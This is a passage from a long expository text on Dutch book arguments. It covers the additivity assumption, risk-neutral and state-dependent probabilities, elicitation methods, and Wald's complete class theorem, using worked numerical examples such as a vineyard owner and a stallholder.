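When the share rises to 120, the probability of its reaching 150 changes from 1/12 to 1/4. Conditioning on the rise gives the same result, so the market's prices look like those of someone who learns by conditioning. But the theorem starts with a complete list of the prices that could follow each event, which has the same role as the plan in Lewis's argument. Suppose that after the rise, traders discover that the share could go to 160 instead of 150. The probability of a second rise is then 1/5, since 160 × 1/5 + 110 × 4/5 = 120. The original distribution did not include this revision, and traders who did not foresee it could not have planned to profit from it.

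Nau holds that the probabilities revealed by bets must obey Bayes' rule at any one time, but that the rule doesn't model how people learn over time. The same seems true of the several-period theorem, which relates today's prices to a schedule of possible later prices but doesn't require anyone to keep to that schedule when something unforeseen happens.

Shafer and Zheng try to do without such a complete description. They treat trading as a game between two players, Investor and Market, and assume no probabilities. They don't specify what other information the players will receive, since often nobody can say in advance. Their principle of coherence is that Investor never has, at the beginning or in any situation that Market's moves create, a strategy that starts with no money and is certain to gain. The principle requires prices to be coherent on each occasion but includes no rule for revising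 opinions.

One of their examples shows why they mention later situations separately. Market announces 0 or 1, and Investor then decides whether to collect that many dollars. If the reference probability assigns probability zero to Market announcing 1, there is no arbitrage at the start. But the rules still allow Market to announce 1, and Investor can then collect a dollar for certain. Similarly, coherence did not restrict the conditional betting rate when the condition had probability zero.

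The theorem also does not require traders to believe the probabilities it derives. A trader who thinks the share has a 60 per cent chance of rising expects it to be worth 108 dollars tomorrow, on average. She may buy it for 100 dollars because she expects a profit. If she revises that probability overnight, by conditioning or in any other way, the market's prices still allow no arbitrage.

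## Why acceptable bets must add up

Every proof so far assumes the opponent can combine trades as he likes. If the agent would accept either of two bets, the opponent may give it both, or ten of each. Nau and McCardle note that de Finetti called the additivity of prices "the foundation of the whole treatment". But additivity is an assumption about the agent, and a sensible agent can violate it.

### Where the proof uses the assumption

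Nau and McCardle assume that an agent who accepts a gamble also accepts it in any other small size, which is part of their definition of an acceptable gamble. They also assume that an agent who accepts two gambles separately accepts their sum. Philosophers call a similar assumption the *package principle*. As *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states it, an agent who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for the two together. This premise is separate from the claim that the agent's degree of belief in a statement fixes the price of a single bet on it.

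The hyperplane proof assumes that the opponent can double, reverse and add trades. It uses this to show that his reachable payoffs form a convex set and that every reachable trade has a weighted sum of zero. If the agent turns down larger trades and combinations, the reachable payoffs may be only a few scattered points. Even if none of these points is a sure gain for the opponent, there may be no hyperplane that separates them from the sure gains.

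Hájek mentions someone who needs a dollar to catch a bus home and will gamble at otherwise unreasonable odds to get it. Suppose such a person has $1.60 and the fare is $2. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, since it gives her a chance of reaching $2, and $1.60 is no more use to her than $1. She would pay the same for a ticket on tails instead. But a ticket's expected payout is at least 60 cents only if its outcome has a probability of at least 0.6, and no probability distribution gives both heads and tails that much.

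If acceptable bets added up, she would buy both tickets and be certain to lose 20 cents. But once she has one ticket she will refuse the other, because buying both would leave her with $1.40, too little to get home. So nobody can inflict a sure loss on her, even though no probability distribution fits the bets she would accept one at a time.

### Refusing to double a bet

An agent can violate additivity without being desperate. Suppose an agent has $100, its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, and it considers heads and tails equally likely. If it bets on the coin, its expected utility is half the logarithm of the product of its two possible levels of wealth, so it accepts the bet if that product is more than 100 × 100 = 10,000.

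Someone offers the agent a bet that wins $55 on heads and loses $30 on tails. The agent would end up with $155 or $70, and 155 × 70 = 10,850, so it accepts. With a bet twice as large, it would end up with $210 or $40, and 210 × 40 = 8,400, so it refuses. The original bet is worth as much to the agent as a gift of $4.16, while the doubled bet is as bad as losing $8.35.

Doubling a bet means adding it to itself, so this agent violates additivity, although its beliefs never change and it always maximises expected utility. Unlike the woman at the bus stop, it accepts only bets with positive expected value under its own probabilities, so a distribution does fit the bets it accepts. But the price it will pay for a ticket depends on what it already owns. Before the bet, it would pay up to 50 cents per dollar of payout for a small fraction of a $1 ticket on heads. After accepting the bet, it would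 pay only 31 cents, because it will already be richer if the coin lands heads.

### Trading without additivity

Consider an agent that judges each trade by its *total position*, meaning what it would own in each state once all its bets were settled. Suppose its preferences among positions are complete, so that for any two positions it either prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose they are also transitive: if it likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, then it likes x at least as much as z. Finally, it always prefers a position that gives it more money in every state. It makes a trade only if it likes the new position at least as much as the old one, and it does all its trading before learning anything about the state. (Choices that an agent makes as uncertainty resolves in stages raise further problems.)

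No series of trades can leave this agent worse off in every state:

1. If it moves through the positions x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, it likes each at least as much as the one before.
2. By transitivity, it likes xₙ at least as much as x₀.
3. If xₙ gave it less money than x₀ in every state, it would prefer x₀, which contradicts step 2.

The proof doesn't mention probabilities or additivity. It doesn't even use completeness, which only ensures that the agent has an answer to every offer.

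The Dutch book in the horse race consisted of three trades at the prices the agent quoted when it held no tickets. Together, these trades would make the agent 10 cents poorer in every state, so if it considers its total position, it must refuse at least one of them. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* likewise says it is not clear why an incoherent agent who cares about the net outcome of all her transactions ought to make all three.

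One agent of this kind ranks positions by how much they pay in their worst state. Suppose there are two states, and its position pays $100 in state 1 and $60 in state 2, written (100, 60). It will give up $30 in state 1 to gain $5 in state 2, because the new position, (70, 65), pays more in its worst state. If it had started from (60, 100), it would have given up $30 in state 2 to gain $5 in state 1. An opponent who could make both trades would take $25 from it in each state. But after the first trade the agent is at (70, 65), and it refuses the second because that would take it to (75, 35). It never accepts a trade that lowers the amount it gets in its worst state, so it can never suffer a sure loss.

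This agent doesn't maximise expected value under any probability distribution. It prefers (100, 100) to (150, 90), which would require state 1 to have a probability of at most 1/6, and to (90, 150), which would require the same of state 2. The two probabilities would then sum to at most 1/3 rather than 1. A curved utility function can't explain the agent's preferences either, because it is indifferent between (100, 100), (150, 100) and (100, 150). At least one state must have a positive probability, and an expected-utility maximiser that likes money would prefer the position with an extra $50 in that state.

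### What additivity adds

Suppose that adding the same payoffs to two positions never changes the agent's preference between them. Then the bets it accepts don't depend on what it already owns. The agent that looks only at the worst state violates this condition, since it accepts the bet (−30, +5) when it holds (100, 60) but refuses it when it holds (60, 100).

An agent that satisfies the condition will accept any number of acceptable bets one after another, so their sum is also acceptable. It will also accept half of any acceptable bet. If it preferred not betting to taking half the bet, it would prefer half the bet to the whole, and would therefore prefer not betting to the whole, which contradicts its accepting the bet. By the three-line proof, none of these combinations loses money in every state. The hyperplane argument then gives a probability distribution under which every bet the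 agent accepts has an expected value of at least zero.

Because the agent's preferences are complete, the same distribution also accounts for the bets it refuses. If the agent prefers not betting to taking a bet, then subtracting the bet's payoffs from both sides shows that it prefers the reverse bet to not betting. The reverse bet therefore has an expected value of at least zero, so the refused bet has an expected value of at most zero. The agent thus chooses by expected value under a single distribution, for bets of any size and from any starting position, though it may use another rule to choose between options with equal expected value.

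The agent that looks only at the worst state also reliably avoids sure losses. Avoiding sure losses therefore gives an agent a single probability distribution for all its choices only when combined with additivity or an equally strong condition.

Nau's theory keeps essentially the same axioms as subjective probability but drops the assumption that acceptable bets can be scaled up and combined. It describes an agent by its betting rates for small amounts of money at its current position. These rates can change with the agent's wealth, just as the logarithmic agent's rate fell from 50 to 31 cents. Nau measures the agent's attitude to uncertainty by how quickly the rates change.

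### Small stakes

In 1985 the economist Menahem Yaari argued that, when the chances are known, an agent must be risk-neutral to avoid Dutch books, caring only about expected payoffs. If so, the logarithmic agent's caution would be a mistake. Nau and McCardle reply that Yaari tacitly assumed additivity by supposing that an agent's preferences stay the same after each exchange. They consider that assumption reasonable only for gambles too small to affect the agent's other preferences. An agent with smooth preferences can be cautious about large bets and still be almost risk-neutral about small ones.

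For the logarithmic agent, the approximation is close when the bet is small. At a hundredth of the original size, the bet wins 55 cents or loses 30. It is worth 12.41 cents to the agent, and twice the bet is worth 24.64 cents, less than a fifth of a cent short of double. At full size, the bet was worth $4.16 to the agent, but twice the bet was as bad as losing $8.35.

Keeping stakes small justifies additivity only near the agent's present position. A thousand small bets can add up to a large one, so the limit must apply to the total. The argument also requires smooth preferences, which an agent that looks only at the worst state doesn't have. At (100, 100), this agent refuses to risk 3 cents to win 5.5, and would still refuse if both amounts were scaled down. The preferences of the woman at the bus stop aren't smooth either, because if she had exactly $2, losing one cent would leave her unable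 to pay the fare.

Ramsey noticed that people may not bother with very small bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that money may still reasonably approximate what bets are worth for some range of stakes, but observes that restricting bets to that range further limits when an opponent could inflict a sure loss. A limited range may be enough for de Finetti's purpose of measuring an agent's probabilities, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to show that incoherence is always irrational.

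### Stakes in utility and in prize tickets

Ramsey wanted people to bet at the same odds for any stake, with the stakes "measured in terms of ultimate values". Doubling the logarithmic agent's bet in utility means squaring the ratios by which its wealth changes. Winning then multiplies its wealth by 1.55 × 1.55 and losing by 0.7 × 0.7, leaving it with $240.25 or $49. The product is about 11,772, so the agent no longer refuses the doubled bet.

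The difficulty is finding the utilities. Philosophers usually define them with a representation theorem, which derives both utilities and probabilities from an agent's preferences. Hájek points out that this could make the Dutch book argument redundant, because the representation theorem is already an argument for probabilities.

Such a theorem may also assume what a critic of additivity denies. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt suspects that theorists choose some of their axioms to obtain expected utility. He quotes Richard Jeffrey, who wrote that one of his own axioms "is there because we need it". Other systems rely on some form of independence axiom, which requires that preferences between options not depend on what the options have in common. Skyrms, who defends both kinds of argument, concluded that any serious criticism of Dutch book arguments must also question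 utility theory, but a critic may be happy to reject both.

Cedric Smith, whose 1961 theory allowed separate buying and selling prices, proposed another way to make stakes add up, using tickets for a prize as the stakes. Suppose a draw will pick one of 1,000 tickets, and the agent owns 100, so it has a 10 per cent chance of winning. It now bets on a coin toss, winning 55 tickets on heads and losing 30 on tails. Its chance of the prize becomes 15.5 or 7 per cent, for an average of 11.25, a gain of 1.25 points. Doubling the bet raises the average to 12.5 per cent, which doubles the gain to 2.5 points. The only possible outcomes are winning the prize or not, so there is no curved utility function to stop the gains from adding up.

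But the agent has to accept that each ticket has a one in a thousand chance of being drawn, and to combine this chance with its own probability for the coin. Smith's method therefore uses given chances, which de Finetti had avoided, but only for the draw and not for the event the agent is betting on.

Smith's tickets also don't help with an agent that looks only at the worst state. It refuses because the bet could reduce its chance of the prize to 7 per cent. The tickets remove the effect of curved utility, but we still have to assume that the agent averages over the states.

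### Schick's objection

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that Dutch book arguments assume that the value of a bet doesn't depend on the bets that accompany it. Armendt identifies the step in question. Suppose A and B cannot both happen, and write V for the value of a ticket or a set of tickets. The argument for additivity needs

V(A) + V(B) = V(A and B tickets together) = V("A or B" ticket).

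Someone who denies the equality on the right values the same payoffs differently under two descriptions, which is the inconsistency Ramsey complained about. But consistency doesn't require the equality on the left. Someone can value the tickets on A and B at 30 cents each, and both the pair and the "A or B" ticket at 50 cents. Her values don't depend on how the payoffs are described, and she refuses to pay 60 cents for the pair, so there is no Dutch book.

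Armendt describes another bettor with a bus to catch. He would take either of two bets but not both, because if he lost both he would have to walk.

Armendt replies that people who refuse combined bets because they dread larger losses should also refuse to double a single bet. Their objection is therefore to an earlier assumption, that betting rates don't depend on the size of the stake. He defends this assumption as part of the ordinary notion of belief. How strongly someone expects a storm tomorrow shouldn't depend on whether they might lose their boat and their life or only have to carry an umbrella, even if they take more care when more is at stake. In his view, someone who denies this is rejecting the Bayesian idea of degrees of belief rather than finding a fallacy in the argument.

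This fits the logarithmic agent, which refuses to double a bet. But Armendt admits that his reply doesn't cover packages worth more than the sum of their parts. He mentions someone who would pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together cover the same risks, and says plausible examples are hard to find.

The agent that looks only at the worst state provides many such cases. Starting from $100 in every state, it would pay nothing for a $1 ticket on A and nothing for a $1 ticket on A not happening, but it would pay up to $1 for the pair. Doubling the stakes doubles these prices, so its buying prices per dollar of payout are the same at every stake, and they still don't add up. Armendt could say that this agent's prices don't express its degrees of belief, but he would need a reason other than the risk of a sure loss, because the agent never faces that risk.

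Bets can also interfere with each other by changing what is likely. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so if he bets on Labour he becomes less confident about her mood. One might restrict the Dutch book argument to bets that don't interfere, but it would then not count against beliefs that violate the axioms only in cases where bets do interfere.

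Additivity is even harder to defend for infinitely many bets. Frank Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden, which she wants above all to avoid. Taking each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, but if she takes them all, she is expelled. They conclude that a rational person can consider each of infinitely many bets favourable and the whole package unfavourable.

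Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch Books*, keep part of the assumption by applying de Finetti's principle only to bets that rank the states in the same order, so that no bet in the package offsets the losses on another. This leads to rank-dependent utility theory, in which the weight on a state depends on how its outcome compares with the others. An agent who considers only the worst state is an extreme case, with all the weight on the lowest outcome. Even this agent adds up the values of two bets if both have their lowest payoff in the same state, because the lowest payoff of the pair is then the sum of the two bets' lowest payoffs.

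## What the derived probabilities measure

If an agent will take together any small bets it would take separately, and no combination of them guarantees a loss, its prices are expected values under some probability distribution. When the agent maximises expected utility, these probabilities match its beliefs only if an extra dollar is worth the same to it in every state.

### Belief multiplied by the value of money

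Suppose the agent believes that state s has probability p(s), will have wealth w(s) in that state, and has a smooth utility function u. An opponent offers it a small quantity a of a gamble that pays x(s) dollars in state s. Accepting changes the agent's wealth in state s by a × x(s), and so changes its utility there by about a × x(s) × u′(w(s)). Here u′ is *marginal utility*, the rate at which utility rises with each extra dollar. The agent's expected utility therefore changes by about

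a × Σₛ p(s)u′(w(s))x(s),

and the agent accepts if this is positive. Each payoff has the weight p(s)u′(w(s)), not p(s).

To find the agent's prices, consider a ticket that pays 1 dollar in state s and costs q(s). The payout adds p(s)u′(w(s)) to expected utility, while the cost, which the agent bears in every state, subtracts q(s) × Σₜ p(t)u′(w(t)). The two are equal when

q(s) = p(s)u′(w(s)) / Σₜ p(t)u′(w(t)).

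These prices are never negative and sum to 1, so they look like probabilities. Economists call them *risk-neutral probabilities*, because an agent that cared only about its average payoff would quote these prices only if they matched the probabilities it believed.

For example, a vineyard owner will have $200 if the summer is dry and $100 if it is wet. She thinks the two are equally likely, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so her marginal utility is 1 divided by her wealth. The weights are 1/2 × 1/200 = 0.0025 for a dry summer and 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.005 for a wet one. Dividing each by their sum gives implied probabilities of 1/3 for a dry summer and 2/3 for a wet one.

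She will therefore pay up to about 67 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the summer is wet, although she thinks the chance of that is only one half. At 60 cents, the ticket would leave her with $199.40 after a dry summer or $100.40 after a wet one. The product of these is 20,019.76, which is more than the 200 × 100 = 20,000 she starts with, so her expected utility rises. At 70 cents the product is only 19,989.79, so she refuses. The ticket is worth more to her than its average payout because it insures her against a bad year.

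Her neighbour has the same utility function but will have $150 whatever the weather. He thinks a wet summer has a probability of 2/3, and he quotes the same prices as she does. An observer who saw only these prices couldn't tell which of them expected a wet summer.

The difference between belief and price can be much larger. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a foreigner who asks a local expert which candidate will win an election. The expert believes one candidate will win, but considers that outcome so disastrous that she wouldn't care about any money she received if it happened. Her marginal utility of money in that state is zero, so she would pay nothing for a ticket on that candidate.

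### When utility depends on the state

An observer who knew that the vineyard owner and her neighbour both had logarithmic utility could tell them apart with larger bets. If each were promised an extra $50 only in a wet summer, her price for a ticket on a wet summer would fall to about 57 cents, and his to 60. But this test assumes that a wet summer affects how much they value money only by changing how much they have.

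Without that assumption, any strictly positive distribution r can serve as the agent's belief. For each state s, replace the utility function u with

vₛ(x) = [p(s)/r(s)] × u(x).

Then r(s)vₛ(x) = p(s)u(x) in every state, so every option has the same expected utility as before. An observer who insists that the vineyard owner is 90 per cent sure of a dry summer can multiply her utility by 5/9 in a dry summer and by 5 in a wet one. On this account, she hardly expects rain but would value money nine times as much if it came, other things being equal. The account fits every choice she makes between bets on the weather, however large the stakes.

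Economists call utility that varies in this way *state-dependent*. Some forms of it do show up in betting. Baccelli discusses a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. She would like to know what he thinks of her chances.

In one version of the case, Mr Smith thinks she is as likely to live as to die, but he would become more cautious if she died. His utility for x dollars is x if she lives and √x if she dies. He can bet on her death or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. Both bets offer the same prize. If the prize is $100, the bet on her death has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the other bet 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the less likely event. If the prize is $9, the expected utilities are 1.5 and 0.9, so he bets on her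 death. His apparent opinion depends on the size of the prize, although his beliefs stay the same.

In another version, Mr Smith would renounce worldly goods if his wife died, so more money would then make him worse off. He thinks she has a 2/3 chance of surviving, and his utility for x dollars is x if she lives and −x if she dies. The formula then prices a ticket on her death at −1 dollar and a ticket on her survival at 2 dollars. At these prices an opponent can take money from him whether she lives or dies, yet his expected utility does not fall, because he is glad to lose money if she dies. The argument from sure losses therefore applies only to agents that want more money in every state.

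### Changing the unit of payment

Implied probabilities also depend on the currency in which the tickets pay. Suppose that in a year a euro will be worth either $1.50 or $0.75, and a trader prices a $1 ticket on each outcome at 50 cents. If neither currency earns interest, a euro must cost 0.5 × 1.50 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.125 dollars today.

Now the trader prices a ticket that pays 1 euro if the euro is strong. A euro is worth $1.50 in that state, so the ticket is worth 75 cents today, or two thirds of a euro. The implied probability of a strong euro is therefore 1/2 when the trader bets in dollars and 2/3 when the trader bets in euros. The trader is coherent and has used the same valuations for both tickets.

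Switching to another unit multiplies each state's implied probability by the new unit's value in that state, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Financial economists call this a change of numéraire. An agent whose utility is linear in dollars reveals its beliefs when it bets in dollars, but it reveals them when it bets in euros only if the exchange rate is the same in every state. To know which unit reveals the agent's beliefs, an observer must already know which unit the agent values equally in every state.

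### Other ways of asking

De Finetti hoped to avoid the effects of curved utility by keeping the stakes small. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that small stakes are not enough. The vineyard owner's price, for example, is about 67 cents even for a tiny ticket. Kadane and Winkler also required the expert's fortune, apart from the bets, to be independent of the event. She may be unsure how rich she will be, but the probabilities of her possible fortunes must be the same whether or not the event happens. Her average marginal utility is then the same in both cases and cancels out of the formula.

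The condition excludes many of the people one would want to ask. According to Nau and McCardle, Kadane and Winkler noted that a person's probabilities are often of interest for exactly those events in which she has a stake, in money or reputation. The condition also doesn't help with the election expert, who may have no money riding on the result but for whom money would still lose its value if the candidate won.

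A better method of questioning might solve the problem. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) analyzes three methods. One uses promissory notes, which are the same as de Finetti's tickets. In the lottery method, the expert compares winning a prize if the event happens with winning the same prize at a known chance, and reports the chance at which she is indifferent. A scoring rule pays the expert according to how close her stated probability is to 1 if the event happens, or to 0 if it doesn't.

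All three methods recover the expert's belief if her utility is linear in money. If her utility is curved but she has no other stake in the event, the lottery method still works with a prize of any size, because both options pay either the prize or nothing and differ only in the chance of winning. The other two methods become exact only as the payments approach zero. For example, someone with logarithmic utility and $100 would pay at most $38.20 for a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads.

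All three methods can fail when a person has curved utility and other stakes in the event. For small payments, a dollar is worth twice as much to the vineyard owner in a wet summer as in a dry one, say 2 units of utility rather than 1. In the lottery method, a $1 prize for a wet summer is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1 to her, and the same prize at a known chance c is worth 1.5c, so she reports a chance of 2/3. Under a common scoring rule, if she states a probability of r for a wet summer, she loses the square of her error, which is (1 − r)² dollars if it is wet and r² if it is dry. She minimises 2(1 − r)² + r², so she again answers 2/3, the same number as her ticket price.

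### Agreement in the market

Trade creates a further difficulty for anyone who wants to read beliefs from prices. Suppose Ann and Ben each have $150 whatever the weather, and both have logarithmic utility. Ann thinks a wet summer has a probability of 0.8, and Ben thinks 0.4. Before they trade, their betting rates equal their beliefs, so Ann would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that Ben would sell for 40. At a price of 60 cents, Ann wants to buy exactly 125 tickets and Ben wants to sell exactly 125. They then have:

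| | Belief in a wet summer | Wealth if wet | Wealth if dry | Betting rate on a wet summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | $200 | $75 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 0.4 | $100 | $225 | 0.60 |

Ann and Ben still hold their original beliefs. Ann thinks a wet summer is twice as likely as Ben does, but she has bet so much on it that further winnings are worth less to her. While their rates differed, a third party could have bought tickets from Ben, sold them to Ann at a higher price and kept the difference. Nau and McCardle treat this as a sure loss for the group. If people can freely trade tickets on every state, the group avoids a sure loss only when everyone has the same risk-neutral probabilities.

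Kadane and Winkler called this result "startling and unreasonable". An expert's prices in such a market depend on her own beliefs and needs and on those of everyone she could trade with. Nau and McCardle add that nobody can easily tell why an agent's rate has moved. Ann's rate fell from 0.80 to 0.60 because she traded, but a dry forecast could have had the same effect.

The common rate need not be an average of what people believe. Suppose everyone in a district owns a vineyard like the first woman's and thinks wet and dry summers are equally likely. They would all like insurance against a wet summer, but nobody is in a position to sell it, so the price of a ticket stays at 67 cents. Consider a claim on one owner's wealth, which pays $200 after a dry summer and $100 after a wet one. They all expect it to pay $150 on average, but its market price is 200 × 1/3 + 100 × 2/3, or about $133. Investors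 in shares likewise demand a discount on assets that do badly when most people are poor. Nau says the market's distribution therefore represents neither anyone's actual beliefs nor their average.

Exact agreement requires each agent to have a single price for every ticket. If agents buy and sell at different prices, each has a range of implied probabilities, and the ranges only have to overlap. One trader might buy tickets on a wet summer at up to 60 cents and sell from 75, while another buys at up to 45 and sells from 60. Only a probability of 0.60 fits both, so the market's implied probability is more precise than either trader's. Nau and McCardle think real markets usually leave a range of probabilities, partly because of trading costs and partly because people's preferences are incomplete.

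### Whether the mixture is a problem

De Finetti defined probabilities as coherent prices, so for him the vineyard owner's probability of a wet summer is 2/3, and she has no separate probability that could differ from her price. This makes probability easy to measure. But if she sells the vineyard for a fixed sum, her price for the ticket falls to 50 cents, and by de Finetti's definition she now considers a wet summer less likely, although she has learned nothing about the weather.

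Nau accepts that prices combine belief with the value of money but denies that this is a defect. He and McCardle argue that it lets de Finetti's theorem hold without requiring agents to ignore risk. They compare risk-neutral probabilities with temperature, though they admit that the analogy is imperfect. Nobody can measure a body's entropy directly, but it is easy to measure temperature, which depends on how entropy changes with energy. Heat flows between bodies until their temperatures are equal, much as trade moves wealth between people until their risk-neutral probabilities are equal.

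A better argument for their view is that an agent can often make good decisions without separating the two components. Nau and McCardle give the example of a company deciding whether to build a plant that will return $180 next year in a good state and $60 in a bad one. The plant costs $104 now, or $112.32 if the company waits a year, and waiting requires a licence. With the licence, the company would build only in the good state, making a profit of $67.68. The riskless interest rate is 8 per cent, and a share that costs $20 today will be worth $36 in the good state and $12 in the bad one.

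The share's price implies a probability of 0.4 for the good state, since (0.4 × 36 + 0.6 × 12)/1.08 = 20. The licence is therefore worth 0.4 × 67.68/1.08, or about $25.07. The company could get exactly the same payoffs by buying 2.82 shares and borrowing $31.33, which would cost $25.07 today. If the managers believe that the good state has a probability of 0.5, the share's expected return is 20 per cent, and discounting the licence's expected payoff at that rate gives $28.20. At that price, they would pay about $3 more than the same payoffs cost in the market. Their belief affects how many shares they want to hold, but not what the licence is worth.

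An agent can also learn without separating her beliefs from the value of money to her. In a later paper, Nau shows that risk-neutral probabilities follow Bayes' rule as long as the agent cares about the evidence only for what it indicates about the hypothesis. Suppose the vineyard owner hears a forecast that is twice as likely to be issued before a wet summer as before a dry one. Her belief moves from even odds to two to one in favour of a wet summer. Money is still worth twice as much to her in a wet summer, so her betting odds should now be four to one. Applying Bayes' rule directly to her old betting odds of two to one gives the same answer.

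Mrs Smith wants to know how likely she is to survive, and none of this helps her, because her husband's bets combine his medical opinion with how he would feel about money as a widower. Nau's approach suits an observer who wants to trade with an agent or predict its trades, but she wants to use her husband's opinion in a decision of her own.

She could simply ask him. Economists generally prefer to infer beliefs from preferences, partly to make sure that the beliefs are ones the person would act on. To do this they need an additional assumption. Kadane and Winkler assume that the expert has no stake in the event, while Savage's theory includes axioms that make utility independent of the state.

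The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler instead use preferences between hypothetical options. Mr Smith might say how he would choose between gambles if the operation had a stipulated chance of success. If his answers showed that a dollar would be worth twice as much to him if his wife died, an observer could divide this factor out of his real betting odds. But nobody can actually offer Mr Smith these gambles, because nobody can set the operation's chance of success to match the question. Baccelli argues that every complete solution to the problem must use preferences that, like these, actual choices can't reveal. If he is right, anyone who wants to measure beliefs separately from the value of money must rely partly on what people report, and an opponent can't take money from people just because their reports are inconsistent.

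### What the existence of a probability asserts

If utility may vary with the state, saying that an agent maximises expected utility under some probability distribution means only that its preferences are additive across states. That is, there is a function fₛ for each state s such that the agent always prefers the option x with the larger total Σₛ fₛ(x(s)). For any strictly positive distribution r, we can call fₛ/r(s) the utility in state s. The expected utility under r is then the same total, so the agent's choices give no reason to prefer one r to another.

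The claim still excludes some agents, such as the one in the last section that ranks positions by their worst state. Starting from (100, 100), that agent is indifferent to an extra $50 in either state alone but prefers (150, 150). Additive preferences don't allow this, so no combination of probabilities and state-dependent utilities describes the agent.

If utility has to be the same function in every state, the claim is stronger, because the functions fₛ must then all be multiples of a single utility function. The cautious Mr Smith's are not. When they are, the multiples determine the probabilities, and the vineyard owner's are 1/2 each. This is the only belief that fits her choices if money matters to her in the same way in both kinds of summer. But the same choices also fit a belief of 90 per cent in a dry summer together with a different pair of utilities, so they can't show that her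 belief is 1/2.

De Finetti's theorem concerns expected payoffs in money rather than expected utility. For the vineyard owner's small bets, it gives the distribution 1/3 and 2/3, and it would give the same distribution for someone who copied her prices without an opinion about the weather.

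## From prices to choices: undominated strategies

De Finetti's theorem applies to an agent that quotes prices or accepts bets, but most choices involve neither. A stallholder, for example, decides in the evening what to sell the next day without quoting odds on the weather. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem covers decisions like hers. Its condition is that she doesn't choose one option when another would be at least as good in every state and better in some, whether or not an opponent could take money from her.

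### Wald's theorem

The stallholder has room for only one product. Ice cream has a utility of 3 to her on a sunny day and 0 on a rainy one, which we can write as (3, 0). Umbrellas are (0, 3) and coffee is (2, 2). She can also choose at random. Tossing a fair coin between ice cream and umbrellas gives an average utility of 1.5 in either weather, so it counts as the option (1.5, 1.5).

Suppose there are finitely many states, and no available option or mixture of options dominates option x. By Wald's theorem, there is a probability distribution over the states under which no available option has a higher expected utility than x. If the probability of sun is p, ice cream has an expected utility of 3p, umbrellas 3(1 − p) and coffee 2. Coffee is best when p is between 1/3 and 2/3, ice cream when p is higher and umbrellas when it is lower. Choosing coffee is therefore consistent with a range of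 probabilities of sun, just as a few prices are usually consistent with a range of probability distributions.

In statistics, a Bayes solution is an option that maximises expected utility under some probability distribution. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, stated the result in terms of procedures that are not Bayes solutions. For each of them, some Bayes solution does at least as well in every state. This property makes the Bayes solutions an "essentially complete" class and gives the theorem its name.

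The proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem again. Let U be the set of utility lists that the agent can reach, including mixtures. U is convex, because any point between two reachable lists is a mixture of them. Let I be the set of improvements on x, the lists that are at least as high as x in every state and higher in at least one. I is also convex, and it shares no point with U because no list in U dominates x. So there are numbers pⱼ, not all zero, and a constant k, such that Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ is at most k for every list u in U and Σⱼ pⱼyⱼ is at least k for every list y in I.

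Improvements can be as close to x as we like, so the weighted sum of x is at least k. But x is in U, so its weighted sum is also at most k and therefore equals k. No reachable list has a higher weighted sum. Adding one unit of utility to x in state j produces an improvement with a weighted sum of k + pⱼ. This is at least k, so pⱼ is not negative. Dividing the pⱼ by their sum turns them into probabilities.

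Rougier (2017) draws the two-state case in *Statistical Decision Theory*. In terms of utilities, the reachable lists fill a region of the page, and each distribution sets the slope of a line. When the line is lowered from above, it first touches the region at the best option under that distribution. Coffee is a corner of the region, so lines of many slopes touch it.

### Why the agent must be able to randomise

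If we replace coffee with newspapers, which have utilities (1, 1), neither ice cream nor umbrellas dominates newspapers, because ice cream is worse in the rain and umbrellas are worse in the sun. Yet no probability of sun makes newspapers the best choice. Whatever the probability, ice cream or umbrellas has an expected utility of at least 1.5, while newspapers have 1.

If the stallholder can choose only among the three products, newspapers are undominated, but no expected-utility maximiser would sell them. If she can also toss a coin to choose between ice cream and umbrellas, the toss gives her expected payoffs of (1.5, 1.5), which dominate newspapers. The proof requires mixtures like this one to make U convex.

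But the stallholder never actually receives 1.5. Suppose she sells ice cream on heads and umbrellas on tails. If we count the coin as part of the state, her utilities are:

| | Sun, heads | Sun, tails | Rain, heads | Rain, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Neither row dominates the other. To say that the coin toss is better in both kinds of weather, we have to assume that heads has a chance of one half whatever the weather, and that she values an even chance of 3 or 0 as much as 1.5 for certain. So Wald's theorem gives probabilities for the weather, but it assumes the chances of the randomising device and utilities of the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern measure with lotteries.

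In *Complete Class*, a post on LessWrong, Abram Demski tries to do without these assumptions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem could turn a ranking of outcomes in each state into utilities, but their axioms already involve chances, so Demski proposes treating the coin as part of the world, as in the table. Suppose the stallholder prefers ice cream to newspapers on a sunny day. Then switching from newspapers to ice cream when the coin lands heads, and changing nothing when it lands tails, can only help her. Her preference can't depend on what happens on tails, and this gives the independence axiom. Demski then uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato to obtain numerical utilities.

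As Demski says, this is a sketch. It gives a reason for independence, but dominance doesn't determine whether gaining 2 on heads makes up for losing 1 on tails. For the coin toss to be worth 1.5 to the stallholder, she must already have preferences about such exchanges and give heads and tails equal weight. The sketch therefore replaces given chances with further assumptions about her preferences.

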